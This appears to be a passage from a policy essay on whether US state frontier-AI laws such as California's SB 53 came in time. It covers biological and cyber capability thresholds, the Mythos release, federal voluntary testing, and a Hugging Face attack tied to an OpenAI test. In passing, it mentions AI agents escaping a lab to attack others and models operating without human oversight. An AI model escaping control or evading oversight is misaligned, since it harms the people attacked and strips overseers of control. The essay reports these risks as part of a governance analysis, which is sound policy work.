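All three laws came after AI models had gained the capabilities that create biological risk. California's law took effect just before models gained the capabilities that create cyber risk, but New York's and Illinois's laws will take effect after.

If Governor Newsom had signed SB 1047 in 2024, it would have taken effect on January 1, 2025, almost five months before Claude Opus 4 came out. A state legislature therefore did act before the biological thresholds, and Newsom's veto delayed California by a year.

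The point at which models can automate AI research is harder to date. In February 2025 OpenAI rated a model "medium" for autonomy, its ability to operate without human oversight. That ability is related to automating research but not the same as it. A year later, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated research, but said the possibility was becoming harder to rule out. Anthropic revised that threshold in its legal framework twice last summer, so the date of crossing also depends on which version is used.

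The biological dates are also less exact than they look, because they show when the companies stopped being confident that their models were safe. Anthropic added the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI was similarly cautious about ChatGPT agent. A dangerous ability may also exist for years before anyone uses it to cause a disaster, so a law that comes after the ability can still precede the harm. No attempt to make a biological weapon with AI is known to have caused mass deaths.

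Anthropic and OpenAI each gave about three months' warning. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in February 2025 that there was a "substantial probability" its next model would need the stronger safeguards, and it released that model in May. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and it applied its "high" safeguards in July. A new California statute usually takes about a year, so a legislature that started work on the day of either warning would have been roughly nine months late.

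SB 53 moved faster than that because Senator Wiener already had a bill to amend. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he proposed the main transparency and whistleblower provisions in July 2025, and they took effect less than six months later. Much of the drafting and debate had already taken place with SB 1047.

### Mythos and the federal response

Anthropic's Mythos is the clearest case so far of a capability arriving while a frontier law was in force. The company released the model to a restricted group in April 2026. According to CSIS, it could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities on its own across major operating systems. This ability helps defenders repair software, but it could help attackers just as much if they found the vulnerabilities first.

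SB 53 already required Anthropic to have a published framework when Mythos came out, and the framework covered cyberattacks. The restricted release probably required a transparency report too, because the law treats letting outsiders use a model as deployment, unless they are mainly helping to develop or evaluate it. A quarterly summary of internal-use risks for January to March would have reached the state at about the time of the release. But the law left Anthropic to decide whether to release the model and to whom, and a company with a looser framework could have released a similar model to everyone.

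The federal government reacted within weeks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate after months in which the White House had dismissed national security concerns about AI. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which future models with major security implications would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe." Read literally, this rule would have been stricter than any a state had enacted.

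The order President Trump issued in June was much weaker. It set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Federal testers can therefore examine a model before the public gets it, which no state official has a right to do. But a company can decline to take part, and the arrangement does not let testers stop a release if they find something alarming.

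On June 12, about two months after Mythos was released, the government also issued a binding export control directive that blocked people who were not U.S. citizens from using Mythos or Fable, another Anthropic model. The government could act quickly because it already had export control powers and didn't need a new statute. But the directive restricted only who could use the models, and did nothing about misuse by Americans or a model acting on its own.

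In October, the White House and leading AI companies released a further voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but thought it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered, including what happens when a company breaks its commitments. The federal government currently has better access to unreleased models than the states do, but the binding duties are in state law.

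### Can early rules lock in mistakes?

People who want to wait argue that a law written now will preserve today's mistaken ideas. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a version of this argument against California's two auditing laws. It objected that the state was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

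A frontier AI law that required a particular test or safeguard could become as outdated as Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. That act, written for heavy steam engines, limited vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament didn't exempt lighter motor vehicles from such rules until 1896.

The three state laws mostly avoid this because they leave thresholds, tests and safeguards to the developers, who can change them. Their definitions are harder to change. Legislators in all three states used the same four kinds of critical safety incident, and California officials concluded that the Hugging Face attack fit none of them. Illinois's governor signed that definition into law on July 6, 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Correcting the definition now means amending three statutes, although New York may be able to make part of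 the correction by regulation.

That is a drawback of acting early, but it doesn't mean California should have waited. Without SB 53, the state would have had no reporting rule in July, and its officials would have had no definition whose flaws they could discover. Waiting can also lock in early choices, as it did with the internet. Companies are already building their testing systems and security around their own ideas, and these will probably be harder to change once billions of people depend on the results.

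The argument is stronger against detailed technical standards than against disclosure duties. OpenAI, which supported both auditing laws, used the occasion to ask Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules, according to Xinhua. Such rules would need an agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities, which doesn't yet exist for many of them.

### Does disclosure prevent anything?

Publishing a safety framework doesn't stop a model from escaping. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency Won’t Be Enough for AI Accountability* argues that mandatory disclosure often achieves little without meaningful implementation and enforcement. It also suggests that disclosure rules can protect large companies, which can afford the paperwork, from smaller rivals. The revenue test in the state laws reduces this disadvantage for smaller companies.

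Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, that "waiting until after the damage is done is a losing strategy" when AI agents can escape a lab and attack others. Vartanian was commenting on California's lawsuit against OpenAI, and called for rules on testing, mandatory incident reports and outside audits. SB 53 has a version of mandatory incident reporting, but not the testing rules or outside audits.

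Supporters can reply that disclosure changes behavior before any harm occurs. A company that has to publish its test results may test more carefully, and one that has publicly promised a safeguard may hesitate to skip it. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, much of SB 53 requires what major companies already claim to do, which makes competition between them fairer. Still, OpenAI had a framework under SB 53 when it ran the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and the framework did not prevent it.

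The California Report defends disclosure mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules, and less as a way to prevent harm. By that standard, SB 53's first year was disappointing. Public information about the Hugging Face attack seems to have come from company announcements, outside researchers and the Attorney General's investigation, not from the law's reporting system. Officials may have learned more from SB 53's confidential reports, but the first public summary isn't due until January 2027. It is too early to call the approach a failure after one year, but the state can't yet point to a rule based on evidence gathered under the law.

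### Do modest laws use up the political will for stronger ones?

Provisions dropped to get a law passed may not be restored later. Passing another law takes more votes, money and attention, and once the first is signed, legislators can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem, and companies can ask for time to see how it works. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) described SB 53 as having traded away safety and liability provisions.

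California's record so far suggests the opposite. In June 2026, CSIS reported that SB 1047's shutdown requirement had lost support and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained it. Newsom revived the idea three months later, Kuang reported. The November recommendations and December bills went further.

It is hard to credit SB 53 with this change, because the political will came mainly from the Hugging Face attack and the incidents around it, and might have been just as strong without the law. But passing a modest law first didn't prevent a stronger response later. The stronger bills came after a serious incident, which is the danger in the evidence dilemma, and California was fortunate that nobody was hurt.

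A weak federal law would be more dangerous than a weak state law because it could stop the states from doing more, as happened with cigarettes. Bullock calls the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but considers it "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. A state law doesn't stop other states from going further. Illinois was free to add an audit requirement to California's text, and California can now copy that requirement.

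### The delay between signing and taking effect

The laws also take effect some time after a governor signs them. The computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a lot of progress happens during even a short delay.

| Law | Delay from signing | Growth in the largest training runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 3 months | 1.5 times |
| RAISE Act | Just over 12 months | 5 times |
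| SB 315, transparency reports and incident reporting | 6 months | 2 times |
| SB 315, safety framework and audit | 18 months | 11 times |

California's ban on unregistered auditors will start more than two years after Newsom signed it, by which time the largest training runs would use about 40 times as much computation. More computation doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous, but after such a long delay, the first audits under these rules will examine models far beyond those legislators had in mind.

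There are practical reasons to wait. Agencies have to hire staff and build secure reporting systems, and auditors have to learn a job that few people do yet. A rushed audit by unqualified people could give the public false confidence. Most of the large developers are already subject to SB 53, so the gap in New York and Illinois is smaller in practice than it appears.

These reasons justify some of the delays better than others. Illinois could have required frameworks in January 2027, because the companies had already written them for California. It had a better reason to postpone audits, though it could have started with a simple compliance check and added harder tasks later. California put its main duties into force in three months. The resulting system has gaps, but the companies had to publish their frameworks before Mythos arrived.

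### Two assessments from late 2026

An October report by John Bailey, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point." Bailey argues that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing a specific biology test into a statute, but it is less convincing as a reason to stop at transparency, because rapid progress also shortens the time a state has to collect evidence and act on it.

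In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* defended SB 53 as a source of evidence and called it a "critical first step." It found that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed had become "serious, documented concerns." Besides better incident reporting, it recommends that California build up its ability to evaluate models and to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. It also predicts that the first decisions about how to carry out the law will shape the state's approach for years, which is a reason to get them right.

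The Carnegie report is not an independent assessment of the California Report, because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, also helped lead the California Report and write the Carnegie report. The Carnegie report is generous to SB 53 when it says the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, because the law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a company or test its models. The report's list of improvements is a better guide to what the state can do now.

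Both reports support disclosure first, but only a timely second step will resolve the dilemma. Timing matters most for automated AI research, because legislators may still be able to act before it happens. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that governments will have to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, according to Newsweek. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, said it would take a "Herculean political feat" to get serious laws in time. If a company automated most of its research in 2027, California's SB 27 would come too late to limit that work unless legislators passed it as an urgency bill.
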